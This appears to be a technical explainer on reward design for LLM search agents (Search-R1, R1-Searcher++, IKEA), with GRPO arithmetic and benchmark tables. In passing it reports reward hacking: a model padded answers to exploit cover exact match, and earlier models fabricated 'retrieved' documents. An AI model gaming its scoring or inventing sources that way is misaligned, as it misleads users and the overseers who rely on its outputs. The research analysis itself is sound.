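# Rewards that teach search agents to search only when they do not know the answer

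## Search agents and why training makes them search too much

A search agent is a language model that can send queries to a search engine, read the results and then answer. It does not always need to search, because it can recall many of the facts that training on huge amounts of text left in its weights (the numbers inside it that training adjusts). Researchers call this parametric knowledge, or just memory. The knowledge boundary is the line between the questions a model can answer from memory and those it cannot. It differs from model to model, and it is blurry because a model answers many questions correctly only some of the time, for example in six attempts out of ten.

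For each question, a search agent must first decide whether to search. It makes sense to look up last night's football score, but looking up the capital of France mostly wastes time. Since 2025, researchers have tried to train this decision directly by rewarding agents for searching only when they cannot answer from memory. Standard training instead pushes agents to search for nearly everything.

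### Search-R1, the usual starting point

Much of this work builds on the system in *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Under its prompt, the model must reason first and can call a search engine any number of times if it lacks some knowledge. When the model writes a query between two special markers, the software searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and adds the top three passages to the text, and the model continues from there. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

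Search agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The model attempts questions, a program scores each rollout, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely. Search-R1 uses a pure outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. It scores answers by exact match, giving 1 if the answer equals the reference answer after normalization (which ignores differences such as capital letters) and 0 otherwise. It gives the model no examples of good searching. *ReSearch* (2025), released the same month, also uses no worked examples.

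Reinforcement learning with a search engine works well. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters trained this way averaged 0.431 on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 0.276 after reinforcement learning without a search engine and 0.304 in a fixed pipeline that retrieves passages for each question and then answers. But a right answer earns a reward of 1 whether the model searches five times or not at all, so the reward does not reinforce the prompt's hint to search only for missing knowledge.

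How that plays out depends on the algorithm. Jin and colleagues mostly used one named PPO, and also tried GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which later work on search agents has largely adopted. GRPO samples a group of rollouts on the same question and grades them on a curve. Each rollout gets an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

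A positive advantage makes the text of that rollout more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. Four rollouts with rewards (1, 1, 0, 0) have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so their advantages are (+1, +1, −1, −1). Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages when nearly all the answers agree, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. With rewards (0, 1, 1, 1), the wrong answer gets −1.73 and each right one gets +0.58. If all four answers are right, the standard deviation is zero and there is no contrast between right and wrong to learn from, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains.

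Suppose that on some question the model is right 60% of the time from memory and 80% of the time after a search. Rollouts that search are rewarded more often, so training makes searching more likely. The same holds for any accuracy gain from searching, even a single percentage point, because the reward does not penalize searching.

### Searching grows as training goes on

Jin and colleagues saw the number of search calls rise during training. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent from scratch on an outcome reward alone, as groundwork for a method that tests during training whether the model can do without search. By step 50, the share of rollouts without a search had fallen to nearly zero. Redundant searches, those issued after the agent had already found enough evidence, climbed to about 50% of all searches.

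The 50% figure depends on how one counts redundant searches. The same paper's final comparison uses a different test, counting a search as redundant if the model's own answer to the query agrees with the retrieved documents. By that test, only 13% to 16% of searches are redundant for agents trained with outcome-only GRPO. The loss of no-search rollouts looks much more solid. Across three Qwen models and seven benchmarks, the outcome-only agents searched on 100% of the questions they could answer from memory, and they averaged 2.2 to 2.9 searches per question.

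Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, give evidence that agents search more as training goes on even when the questions get no harder. (Their method, AKBE, also tests during training whether the model can do without search.) They took questions that a 4-billion-parameter model had answered correctly at step 20 with zero, one or two searches, and tested it on the same questions at step 240. The model searched substantially more in all three groups. Some answers were still right but took extra searches, while others were now wrong, which Chen and colleagues attribute to noisy retrieval. Over the whole run, searches per training batch rose from about 320 to more than 370.

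Image questions show the same pattern. In *TAR*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained two agents that can search the web by text or image. The agents searched on 64% and 67% of questions before reinforcement learning, and on 99% and 96% after outcome-only GRPO. Accuracy also rose by about five and three points, so some of the extra searching may well have helped.

The rise in searching to 100% is a little odd, because an outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages search on questions the model gets right with or without it. The model probably learns to search on hard questions, where searching helps, and carries the habit over to easy ones, where the reward does not correct it.

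### What goes wrong with too much searching, and too little

Over-search means searching for something the model already knows or has already found. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an agent was asked which African hip hop group made the album *Donker Mag*. The agent first wrote in its reasoning that it was not familiar with the album, then searched before answering Die Antwoord. With search switched off, the same model recalled the group and the release date.

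Under-search, the opposite mistake, is answering from memory when a search is needed. In one example, the model was asked which investor the Baupost Group had brought in to run its hedge fund. Without search, it went through several names and settled on Warren Buffett. A single search gave the correct answer, Seth Klarman.

The same agent can search both too much and too little. In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split the rollouts of a 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model into steps and asked the model to answer each search query from memory and the preceding context. It answered correctly for 27.7% of the search steps. Of the steps without a search, 33.98% contained errors, which Wu and colleagues count as under-search. This measure is loose because a step can also fail through bad reasoning when the model has all the facts it needs. Still, an agent like this would not improve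 just by searching less.

The most obvious harm from over-search is added cost and delay. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) measures the cost of each response in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A generated token counts as 1, an input token as 0.25 and a search call as 500. Averaged over nine models, the cost per correct response doubled from 382 to 765 once the models could search. With OpenAI's o4-mini, accuracy rose sharply with the first search and leveled off at around seven searches, while the cost kept rising. These are general-purpose models trained in many different ways, so the results are useful evidence of what over-search costs but much weaker evidence of what causes it.

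Searching can also make answers worse. On questions with no good answer, such as who won a World Cup that has not taken place, the same nine models correctly declined to answer 54.7% of the time without search and only 47.7% with it. Noisy pages can also override a correct memory. Chen and colleagues asked an agent who died first, the film director Maurice Pialat or a woman named Arline Burks Gant. The agent ran four searches and found a page about a different woman, Barbara Stoddard Burks, who died in 1943. It confused her with Gant and answered wrongly. Without search, the model dated Pialat's death to 2003 and Gant's to 2011, and answered correctly.

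The correct answer in that last example may have been a lucky guess, because the question has only two possible answers and the model's reasoning was openly tentative about Gant. A lucky guess here means a right answer from memory on a question the model usually gets wrong. Lucky guesses are why calibration matters so much in this field. Calibration is agreement between how sure a model is, or acts, and how often it is right. A search agent acts sure whenever it skips the search. If its memory is right on 95% of the questions where it skips, that confidence is justified. An agent whose memory is right on only half of them is overconfident, even though half of its unchecked answers still earn full reward.

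### When a search is worth its cost

A simple rule makes all this precise. Let m be the probability that an answer from memory is right, s the probability that the answer is right after searching, and c the cost of the search, in units of right answers. (A cost of 0.05 means that someone would give up five right answers per hundred questions to avoid the searches.) Answering from memory is then worth m on average, and searching is worth s − c. So the agent should search when

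s − c > m

The model's uncertainty is only one side of this. Say c is 0.05. If memory is right 80% of the time but the search engine is excellent and s is 0.98, then 0.93 beats 0.80 and the agent should search, although it would probably have been right anyway. On an obscure question where m is 0.30 and the search engine finds almost nothing, s might be 0.33. Then 0.28 loses to 0.30 and the search is not worth it, although the answer will probably be wrong. (If the agent may decline to answer, that could be better still, but the rule covers only the choice between memory and search.)

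An outcome reward effectively sets c to zero. The best policy is then to search whenever s is even slightly above m, so some over-search is a correct response to a reward that doesn't penalize searching. Xu and colleagues derive a similar rule for rewards that are reduced by a fraction λ when a correct answer used a search. In the notation used here, searching is worthwhile when s − m > λs. If λ is 0.1 and s is 0.8, searching has to add more than eight percentage points of accuracy.

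### Why a tiny bonus pushes so hard

The obvious fix is to put a small c back in, for instance as a bonus for right answers that needed no search. But under GRPO, this can train the model away from correct answers because they used a search. Suppose all four rollouts are right, and the only one that did not search gets a bonus of 0.1. The rewards are (1.1, 1, 1, 1), with a mean of 1.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.043, so the advantages are about (+1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58).

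Making the bonus smaller does not help. With a bonus of 0.001 the advantages are practically the same, because the bonus scales both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. *APR* (2026) derives this for penalties on long answers, and Xu and colleagues prove it for search penalties. The cancellation fails only when the bonus is so small that it is comparable to the tiny constant that software adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Some versions of GRPO, including the one in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026), compute the standard deviation by dividing by one less than the group size. This changes the advantages to +1.5 and −0.5, but the bonus still cancels.

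When one searched answer in a group is wrong, rewards of (1.1, 1, 1, 0) give advantages of about (+0.72, +0.50, +0.50, −1.72), and the bonus hardly matters. When every answer in the group is right, the bonus determines the advantages.

This breaks the link between the bonus and the cost it was supposed to represent. Suppose searching always works on a question, so s is 1, and exactly one of four rollouts in a group relies on memory. If that rollout is right, its advantage is +1.73. If it is wrong, the rewards are (0, 1, 1, 1) and its advantage is −1.73. Training therefore favors memory on average once m passes 0.5, whereas the intended rule with a bonus of 0.01 would favor search until m reached about 0.99. The exact threshold depends on the mix of rollouts, but here a cost meant to be 0.01 has the effect of a cost of 0.5. The model would learn to skip a search that always works even if its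 memory were right only 60% of the time.

Researchers who penalize long answers have run into a similar problem. In an example from *DRPO* (2025), half the answers in a group are wrong, and a length penalty lowers a correct answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. A large enough penalty can therefore make a correct answer's advantage negative even in a group that mixes right and wrong answers. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, traces a decline during an actual training run to negative advantages on long but valid derivations. This happened once most attempts at a problem were succeeding. That run did not divide by each group's standard deviation. Subtracting the group's mean is enough to make a correct answer's advantage negative, and dividing by the standard deviation changes only the size of that advantage.

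The best test on search itself comes from Xu and colleagues, who ran three existing kinds of search penalty at three strengths each on 4,236 image questions. Even at the weakest settings, including a penalty of only 0.01 per search, the share of questions with a search dropped from 98.7% to between 33% and 47%. Accuracy fell from 53.3% to between 43.7% and 50.5%. The test covered one model at one point in training, but the results fit the arithmetic, since the weak penalties removed many searches, including some that the agent needed.

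## R1-Searcher++: a bonus for the correct answer with the fewest searches

*R1-Searcher++* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's attempts at the same question and gives a bonus to whichever correct attempt searched least, rather than subtracting a fixed penalty for each search. The bonus grows with the spread in search counts between attempts. The method doesn't label questions as known or unknown. If one attempt reaches the right answer with no searches and the others use two, those two searches count as avoidable.

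The same team's earlier system, *R1-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), had to address the opposite problem, too little searching. Its first training stage gave the model a reward of 0.5 for searching at least once, whether or not the answer was right, because a Llama model trained without that stage skipped search entirely. The second stage removed this reward and rewarded good answers. The resulting agent averaged 2.30 searches per question, and R1-Searcher++ was designed to reduce that number. The team published R1-Searcher++ at a conference in November 2025 as *Smart-Searcher* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), with some added explanation and one more experiment.

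### Supervised cold start

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) learns to imitate worked examples. The model breaks a question into sub-questions, and for each one it writes either what it remembers inside an "internal" tag or a search query inside an "external" tag. Song and colleagues sampled many solutions without help from a stronger model and kept only those that were correct and used both tags properly. The model trained on the remaining 805 examples six times. The training loss excludes the retrieved documents because the model did not write them.

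The R1-Searcher++ prompt tells the model to "prioritize leveraging your internal knowledge" and to search only when it needs to, whereas the R1-Searcher prompt just let the model search when it was unsure of something. The new prompt therefore encourages the agent to search less even before any reward is applied.

### Rewards for format and answers

Reinforcement learning follows, with 16 rollouts on each of 8,142 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, two collections of multi-hop questions, which require the model to combine several facts. The number of questions from each collection matches the second stage of R1-Searcher. For that stage, R1-Searcher selected questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed ten or more attempts to get right, even with a search engine. If the questions are the same, the model can reliably recall only a few of the answers, and a right answer from memory during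 training is more likely than usual to be a lucky guess.

R1-Searcher++ trains with *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). GRPO normalizes rewards with the mean and standard deviation of each question's group, but REINFORCE++ uses those of the whole batch, which here holds 1,024 rollouts on 64 questions, so a tiny bonus stays tiny. A correct answer that used a search also keeps a positive advantage as long as the batch's mean reward is below 1 (ignoring a small penalty for drifting from the starting model). The size of the bonus now matters, and in R1-Searcher++ it can be twice the reward for a correct answer.

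Each rollout's reward is the sum of three parts. One part, the format reward, is 0 if the rollout follows all the format rules and −2 if it breaks any of them. The model must put its queries inside the external tag and its final answer in a box, and it must not produce garbled text or write its own "retrieved" documents. The last rule addresses a problem seen in the R1-Searcher experiments, where models sometimes made up documents without having searched.

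The answer reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whether or not the model searches. It uses cover exact match, which counts an answer as right if it contains the reference answer. The model soon learned to exploit this by writing longer answers, and Song and colleagues saw it put its entire response in the answer field. They responded by counting any answer of more than ten words as wrong, since the longest reference answer in their data has eight. Even with this limit, a model asked whether *Avatar* or *Titanic* came out first would earn the full point by answering "Avatar or Titanic".

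The R1-Searcher experiments had already produced overlong answers under cover exact match, and R1-Searcher used a word-overlap score instead. R1-Searcher++ uses cover exact match again because the third part of its reward needs each answer to be marked right or wrong.

### The group reward

For each question, count the searches in every rollout and call their standard deviation σ. Then find the smallest number of searches among the correct rollouts. The group reward is

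min(2σ², η) for a correct rollout that used that smallest number

0 for every other rollout

where η is a cap. The accompanying text describes the bonus as based on the standard deviation, but the formula uses its square, the variance. The text also takes the spread over correct responses only, while the formula takes it over all of them. The calculations below follow the formula.

In the conference version, Song and colleagues explain that they multiply by the variance because late in training the rollouts on a question tend to use the same number of searches. A fixed bonus would then go to every correct rollout and no longer favor any of them. Multiplying by the variance makes the bonus zero when all the counts are equal.

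R1-Searcher++ also treats the variance in the number of searches as a sign of how necessary searching is, which is harder to defend. If half the rollouts on a question use no search and half use one, the variance is 0.25 and the bonus is 0.5. If the second half use two searches instead, the variance is 1 and the bonus is 2. The bonus grows with the square of the gap, so skipping search earns the largest bonus on questions where the other rollouts searched a lot. Some of those searches were surely wasteful, but many of these questions are hard, and memory is least likely to be enough on hard questions.

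The variance can also be high when no rollout answers from memory. If 15 rollouts answer correctly after one search each and the sixteenth makes the maximum of eight searches, the variance is about 2.9, and all 15 get the largest possible bonus.

If every rollout in a group searches exactly twice, there is no variance in the number of searches and no bonus, even if the model knows the answer. The reward can only strengthen the skipping of searches if some rollouts already do it. This makes the cold start important, because it teaches the model to answer some sub-questions from memory.

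### An example with eight rollouts

Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts on one question, three answer from memory and one of the three is right. The other five search twice each and are all right.

| Rollouts | Searches each | Answer | Reward each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 1 + min(1.875, η) |
| 2 | 0 | wrong | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | right | 1 |

The mean number of searches is 1.25 and the variance σ² is 0.9375, so the bonus, 2σ², is 1.875. The rollout that guessed right from memory has the fewest searches among the correct ones, so it gets the whole bonus. Without a cap, it earns 1 + 1.875 = 2.875, and the three memory rollouts average 2.875 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.96. Each searched answer earns 1, so answering from memory earns almost as much on average as searching, even though it fails two times out of three and searching always works.

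The cap does not change this, because Song and colleagues set η to 2, which is above 1.875. The lucky guess still earns 2.875 and the average is still 0.96. (They describe η as a limit on the variance, while the formula applies it to the bonus, but the example comes out the same either way.) If σ covers only the correct rollouts, as they say in the text, the variance falls to about 0.56. The lucky guess then earns 2.11 and answering from memory averages 0.70, which is much more sensible.

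The bonus favors searching when every memory rollout in a group is wrong, because the searched answers then have the fewest searches among the correct ones. To include this effect, take a group of 16 rollouts, as in the real training setup, in the same proportions as before, with six from memory and ten with two searches each. Let m be the chance that an attempt from memory is right, and suppose that searching always works. A memory rollout then earns 2.875m on average. A searched one earns 1 + 1.875(1 − m)⁶, because (1 − m)⁶ is the chance that all six memory attempts fail. The two are equal when m is about 0.38. Above that, training favors answering from memory even though searching never fails. In terms of the earlier decision rule, this is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.62 of a right answer for two searches together, which few users would accept.

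The threshold depends on the mix of rollouts, and on many questions it will be higher. If half the rollouts in a group answer from memory and the other half search once, the bonus is only 0.5, and answers from memory must be correct at least two-thirds of the time.

Song and colleagues print an example that looks a lot like a lucky guess. Asked which case came to court first, Miller v. California or Gates v. Collier, their trained agent answered from memory. It dated Miller to 1968 and Gates to 1972, and correctly answered Miller. But the Supreme Court decided Miller in 1973. With that year for Miller and 1972 for Gates, the agent would have given the wrong answer. The answer reward checks only the final answer, so during training a rollout like this one earns the full answer reward, plus the bonus if other rollouts searched.

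### Memorizing what the search engine returned

The last part of R1-Searcher++ tries to increase what the model can answer from memory. When a rollout searches and gets the answer right, remembering the facts it found could save the model a search next time. R1-Searcher++ therefore fine-tunes a second copy of the model as a "rewriter", which receives the question and the retrieved documents and writes a solution that appears to come entirely from memory. If the final answer is still right, the main model learns to imitate the solution.

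The memorization loss is the average negative log-probability that the main model gives to each token of these texts, so it falls as the model becomes more likely to produce them. The full training loss is

loss = −(reinforcement learning objective) + μ × (memorization loss)

with μ set to 0.1, so that memorizing does not crowd out searching.

The conference version includes an example of a rewrite. In the original solution, the model searched for the fourth largest city in Germany, found Cologne, and then wrote that it was not certain of the city's original name. A second search returned the name Colonia Claudia Ara Agrippinensium. In the rewritten version, the model recalls both facts with no sign of doubt. The prompt for producing such rewrites requires this and classes any hint that the information came from outside as a "critical failure".

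So the loss teaches the model the fact about Cologne, but also a habit of stating obscure facts confidently from memory, in this case where the original solution had admitted uncertainty. If the model picks up the tone without the fact, it will sound confident about things it hasn't learned. Nobody has measured how much of each it picks up, but the habit seems risky to imitate for an agent that should search when unsure.

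The case for memorizing also rests on the assumption that retrieved knowledge is "entirely correct". But the same paper suggests that retrieved documents may introduce noise, which could be why fewer searches came with better answers. Checking the final answer removes some bad rewrites, but a solution with a wrong fact in the middle can still pass, as the Miller example shows.

To test whether R1-Searcher++ memorizes, Song and colleagues compared 200 HotpotQA questions from its training set with 200 it had never seen. It averaged 1.04 searches on the familiar questions and 1.44 on the new ones. R1-Searcher, which has no memorization loss, averaged 2.22 and 2.18. Both agents were six to seven percentage points more accurate on the familiar questions. The memorization loss may well explain why R1-Searcher++ searched less on questions it had practiced, but the group reward could have the same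 effect by rewarding attempts from memory on those questions. Repeating the test on an agent trained with the group reward but without the memorization loss would separate the two effects.

### Fewer searches and slightly better answers

Song and colleagues tested the agent on 500 questions each from HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and a harder multi-hop benchmark called MuSiQue, and on the 125 questions in Bamboogle. All the agents used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and searched a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Averaged over the four benchmarks, R1-Searcher++ made 1.61 searches per question, compared with 2.30 for R1-Searcher and 3.42 for Search-R1. Its judged accuracy was 55.2%, compared with 52.9% for R1-Searcher and 48.6% for Search-R1.

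These counts amount to 30.0% fewer searches than R1-Searcher and 52.9% fewer than Search-R1. The paper's introduction reports a 42.9% reduction "compared to vanilla RL-based approaches", which matches neither figure nor their average of about 41.5%.

The drop in searches is large, but the gain in accuracy is much less certain. R1-Searcher++ answered 881 of the 1,625 questions correctly, 28 more than R1-Searcher. But R1-Searcher is ahead on three of the four benchmarks by F1, a score based on the words an answer shares with the reference answer. The safest reading is that R1-Searcher++ is about as accurate as R1-Searcher with 30% fewer searches, which would still be useful. In *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, Sun, Wu and Mao (2026) also found a small gain in accuracy. They compared the agents on seven benchmarks with the same size of Qwen model, and reported average accuracies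 of 62.8% for R1-Searcher++, 61.2% for R1-Searcher and 60.4% for Search-R1.

But the 30% saving almost disappeared when Song and colleagues replaced the Wikipedia copy with live Google search. On Bamboogle, R1-Searcher's average number of searches dropped from 2.17 to 1.72, while R1-Searcher++'s barely changed, from 1.74 to 1.70. On a second benchmark, Frames, R1-Searcher averaged 1.86 searches with Google and R1-Searcher++ averaged 1.77. Many of R1-Searcher's extra searches were probably repeated tries after the Wikipedia retriever had returned nothing useful. R1-Searcher++ was still more accurate with Google, by 7.2 percentage points on Bamboogle and 1 point on Frames.

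### How much of this comes from the group reward

R1-Searcher++ changes several things at once, so the headline comparison is weak evidence of what the bonus itself does. The ablations are more informative because they remove one part of the method at a time. Song and colleagues ran them on the two benchmarks that supplied no training questions.

| Version | Bamboogle: accuracy | Bamboogle: searches | MuSiQue: accuracy | MuSiQue: searches |
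|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 | 1.74 | 32.8 | 2.06 |
| No group reward | 56.8 | 1.91 | 32.4 | 2.37 |
| No memorization loss | 57.2 | 1.84 | 29.4 | 2.09 |
| Neither of the two | 54.4 | 1.92 | 31.2 | 2.40 |
| No cold start | 56.8 | 1.96 | 31.6 | 2.49 |
| Cold start only | 45.6 | 0.94 | 19.4 | 1.03 |
| R1-Searcher | 54.4 | 2.17 | 31.4 | 2.61 |

Without the group reward, the search count rises from 1.74 to 1.91 on Bamboogle and from 2.06 to 2.37 on MuSiQue. This bonus thus reduces searches by about 9% and 13%, well below the headline 30%. Even without both the group reward and the memorization loss, the agent searches less than R1-Searcher does. The rest of the reduction may come from the cold start, the prompt that favors memory, and the lack of an early reward for searching.

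The model after the cold start alone searches about once per question. That is too little, because its accuracy is 14 percentage points lower than the full method's on Bamboogle and 13 points lower on MuSiQue. The R1-Searcher experiments showed how such under-search can go wrong. A fine-tuned model had to find out when the last British king from the House of Hanover died. It decided from memory that this was George III, searched for his date of death, and gave it as the answer. The search worked fine but could not fix the mistake, because the mistake was in the step that the model had not looked up. (The last king was William IV.)

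Reinforcement learning then raises the number of searches from about one to about two, even with the group reward in place. During training, the number dips slightly, climbs for a while and levels off. The model starts out searching too little and learns that searching helps, so the bonus acts more like a limit on that increase, rather than teaching a model that searches too much to search less.

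*HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) warns that penalties based on the number of retrievals, among which it includes R1-Searcher++, may teach a model to avoid searching even when it needs to. The eight-rollout example shows how that could happen. But it is somewhat reassuring that the trained agent still averages more than one search per question on every benchmark, and that removing the bonus does not make it more accurate.

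The table does not clearly show that the bonus improves accuracy. The differences of 2.4 and 0.4 percentage points amount to three questions on Bamboogle and two on MuSiQue. Oddly, removing the memorization loss alone lowers accuracy on MuSiQue more than removing both it and the group reward. Differences of a point or two in this table are probably noise.

### Less searching, or better-aimed searching?

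An agent that had learned what it does and doesn't know would skip only the searches it didn't need. Song and colleagues examine this indirectly by counting searches separately for the questions each agent answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly.

| Agent | Searches when right | Searches when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Searcher++ | 1.41 | 1.78 | 0.37 |
| R1-Searcher | 2.16 | 2.52 | 0.36 |
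| Search-R1 | 3.30 | 3.60 | 0.30 |

R1-Searcher++ makes 0.75 fewer searches than R1-Searcher when it is right and 0.74 fewer when it is wrong. If it were mainly skipping searches on questions it knew, the count would probably fall more for right answers. The nearly equal drop suggests that it searches less in general. The relative difference is slightly more favorable, since wrong answers took 26% more searches than right ones for R1-Searcher++ and 17% more for R1-Searcher.

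Both readings are weak, because many answers are right only because the agent searched, not because the model already knew them. Wrong answers probably come more often from questions with many steps, which take more searches whatever the agent knows. The two agents also got different sets of questions right, so the rows aren't directly comparable. An average of 1.41 could mean that the agent searches once or twice on nearly every question, or that it skips search on a third of questions and searches twice on the rest. Only the second pattern would suggest that it decides whether to search based on what it knows.

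The paper's examples give mixed evidence that the bonus prevents unnecessary searches. In the best one, the question is who was US president in the year Citibank was founded. The agent searches for the year, finds 1812, and recalls without another search that James Madison was president then. An agent trained without the bonus searched three times for the same answer. But the agent that relied on its memory for the date of Miller v. California also searched to check whom the Hubble Space Telescope is named after.

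A proper test would use a no-search probe, which samples answers with search switched off, to find the test questions that the model can answer from memory. It would then check whether the bonus removed searches mainly from those questions. The closest figure in the paper is for the untrained model, which answered 19.3% of the questions correctly without search, averaged over the four benchmarks. This suggests that the agent could safely skip searching altogether on only a few questions, and that most of the avoidable searches had to be for single steps like the one about Madison.

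## IKEA: opposite incentives for right and wrong answers

In R1-Searcher++, a wrong answer earns nothing, whether or not the agent searched. IKEA (Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning Agent), which another team released in May 2025, gives a wrong answer a slightly higher reward if the agent searched at least once. A right answer earns more the fewer searches the agent made. The idea is that an agent that answers wrongly probably lacks the knowledge, so it should have searched.

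### Prompt and training questions

The prompt strongly favors memory over search. It tells the model to recall what it knows, break the question into sub-questions if that helps, and search only when it meets "a clear knowledge gap or uncertainty". It allows any number of searches but states that "0 is preferable".

IKEA chose its training questions by testing whether the model could answer them from memory. The model saw three worked examples and then tried each question several times. A question counted as easy if at least one attempt was right, and as hard otherwise. The training set took 4,000 easy and 4,000 hard questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries, and the same numbers from HotpotQA. IKEA argues that an agent trained only on easy questions would stop searching, because answering from memory would usually earn more reward, while an agent trained only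 on hard questions would search for everything.

The knowledge label affects only this mix. The reward formula is the same for easy and hard questions, so the agent has to learn the difference from which of its attempts succeed.

### The reward

A rollout that follows the format rules earns

1 + r₊ × (1 − RT ÷ RTmax) if the answer is right

0 if the answer is wrong and the agent did not search

r₋ if the answer is wrong and the agent searched at least once

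RT is the number of searches in the rollout and RTmax is the maximum number. The bonus for a right answer is at most r₊, and r₋ is a small consolation reward. A rollout that breaks the format rules gets −1. The developers set r₊ to 0.6, r₋ to 0.05 and RTmax to 3, which gives these rewards:

| Searches | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.05 |
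| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

Unlike in R1-Searcher++, the reward for a rollout doesn't depend on how often the other rollouts searched. It also doesn't depend on whether the search was useful. An agent that answers incorrectly gets the same 0.05 for one irrelevant query as for three careful ones.

### When memory and one search earn the same

As before, let m be the chance that an answer from memory is right and s the chance that it is right after searching, here just once. Answering from memory earns m(1 + r₊) on average. Searching once earns the larger reward with probability s and the consolation reward otherwise, or s(1 + r₊(1 − 1/RTmax)) + (1 − s)r₋. The two are equal when m is

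m* = [s(1 + r₊(1 − 1/RTmax)) + (1 − s)r₋] ÷ (1 + r₊)

Above m*, the average reward favors memory, and below it, searching.

Take r₊ = 0.5, r₋ = 0.05 and RTmax = 5 as an illustration. If a search leads to a right answer 70% of the time, m* is about 0.66. If it does so only 30% of the time, m* drops to about 0.30. The values IKEA actually trained with give slightly lower thresholds, 0.62 and 0.28. With those values the formula simplifies to roughly

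m* = 0.84s + 0.03

So where search is poor, the reward favors answers from memory that are wrong two times in three. That is still the better choice for an agent that must answer, because searching would be wrong seven times in ten. But IKEA gives no credit for admitting ignorance. Without a search, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer, while a guess could earn 1.6. Someone who sees the agent answer without searching can't tell whether its memory is good or the search engine is bad.

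In the earlier decision rule, the penalty for searching is the gap between s and m*. It is about 0.08 of a right answer when s is 0.7, and 0.125 when searching always works. When s is below 0.2, the penalty is negative because the consolation reward outweighs the lost bonus. The agent then does better by searching even if its memory is slightly more reliable than the search engine.

The penalty for searching grows quickly on multi-hop questions, which often need more than one search. If an agent needs three searches to be right 70% of the time, it would get the same average reward by answering from memory and being right only about 45% of the time.

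### Why a reward of 0.05 can matter

These thresholds compare average rewards, but IKEA trains with GRPO, which divides advantages by each group's standard deviation. Suppose one search always works on a question, and the group has 16 rollouts, as in IKEA. By average reward, answers from memory have to be right about 88% of the time before training favors them. Under GRPO, that threshold drops to about 79% if half of the rollouts use memory and half search once, and to 50% if only one rollout uses memory, as in the earlier example.

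GRPO also gives r₋, the small reward for searching when the final answer is wrong, far more influence than its size suggests. Suppose four rollouts on a question are all wrong and only one of them searched. Without r₋, the rewards are all zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. With r₋, they are (0.05, 0, 0, 0), and training pushes the agent toward searching. IKEA keeps r₋ much smaller than r₊ to prevent excessive searching, but in a group like this its size cancels out when GRPO normalizes the rewards. The same happens to a tiny no-search bonus when every answer is right.

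Groups in which all 16 rollouts fail are probably common, since half the training questions are hard. If an agent answers a question correctly 5% of the time, all 16 rollouts will fail 44% of the time. The consolation reward therefore controls training in these groups, much as the bonus does in groups where every rollout succeeds.

### How often the trained agents search

The developers trained four agents, starting from the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The base models have only learned to predict text, while the instruct models have also learned to follow instructions. They tested the agents on 512 easy and 512 hard questions from each of Natural Questions, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and PopQA (a set of single-fact questions). They used the 3B instruct model's answers to decide which questions were easy, and kept the same split for the 7B agents.

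In the table, the figure before each slash is for easy questions and the figure after it is for hard questions. The last column is the average exact match over the four benchmarks.

| Starting model | Searches: Natural Questions | Searches: HotpotQA | Searches: PopQA | Searches: 2Wiki | Exact match, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B base | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.05 / 1.14 | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.19 / 1.39 | 68.5 / 28.7 |
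| 3B instruct | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.04 / 1.13 | 1.00 / 1.02 | 1.15 / 1.21 | 70.4 / 26.5 |
| 7B base | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.01 / 1.08 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.03 / 1.23 | 71.7 / 30.5 |
| 7B instruct | 0.59 / 0.89 | 0.60 / 1.20 | 0.56 / 1.09 | 0.93 / 1.38 | 70.3 / 29.8 |

Three of the four agents search about once on nearly every question, easy or hard. They seem to have learned not to search twice, which is useful but has little to do with recognizing when they already know the answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes IKEA as teaching the agent to "search only when its own knowledge is insufficient". Only the 7B instruct agent does anything like that. It averaged 0.59 searches per question on easy Natural Questions, so it skipped search on at least 41% of them.

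The instruct agent seems to skip search at the right times on easy questions. It scores 74.6% on easy Natural Questions, almost the same as the 7B base agent's 74.8%, though the base agent searches about once per question. On hard Natural Questions, the instruct agent must have skipped search at least 11% of the time, and it scores 32.2% against the base agent's 37.9%. Skipped searches may not explain the whole gap, because the two agents started from different models, and the instruct agent is three points ahead on hard HotpotQA questions.

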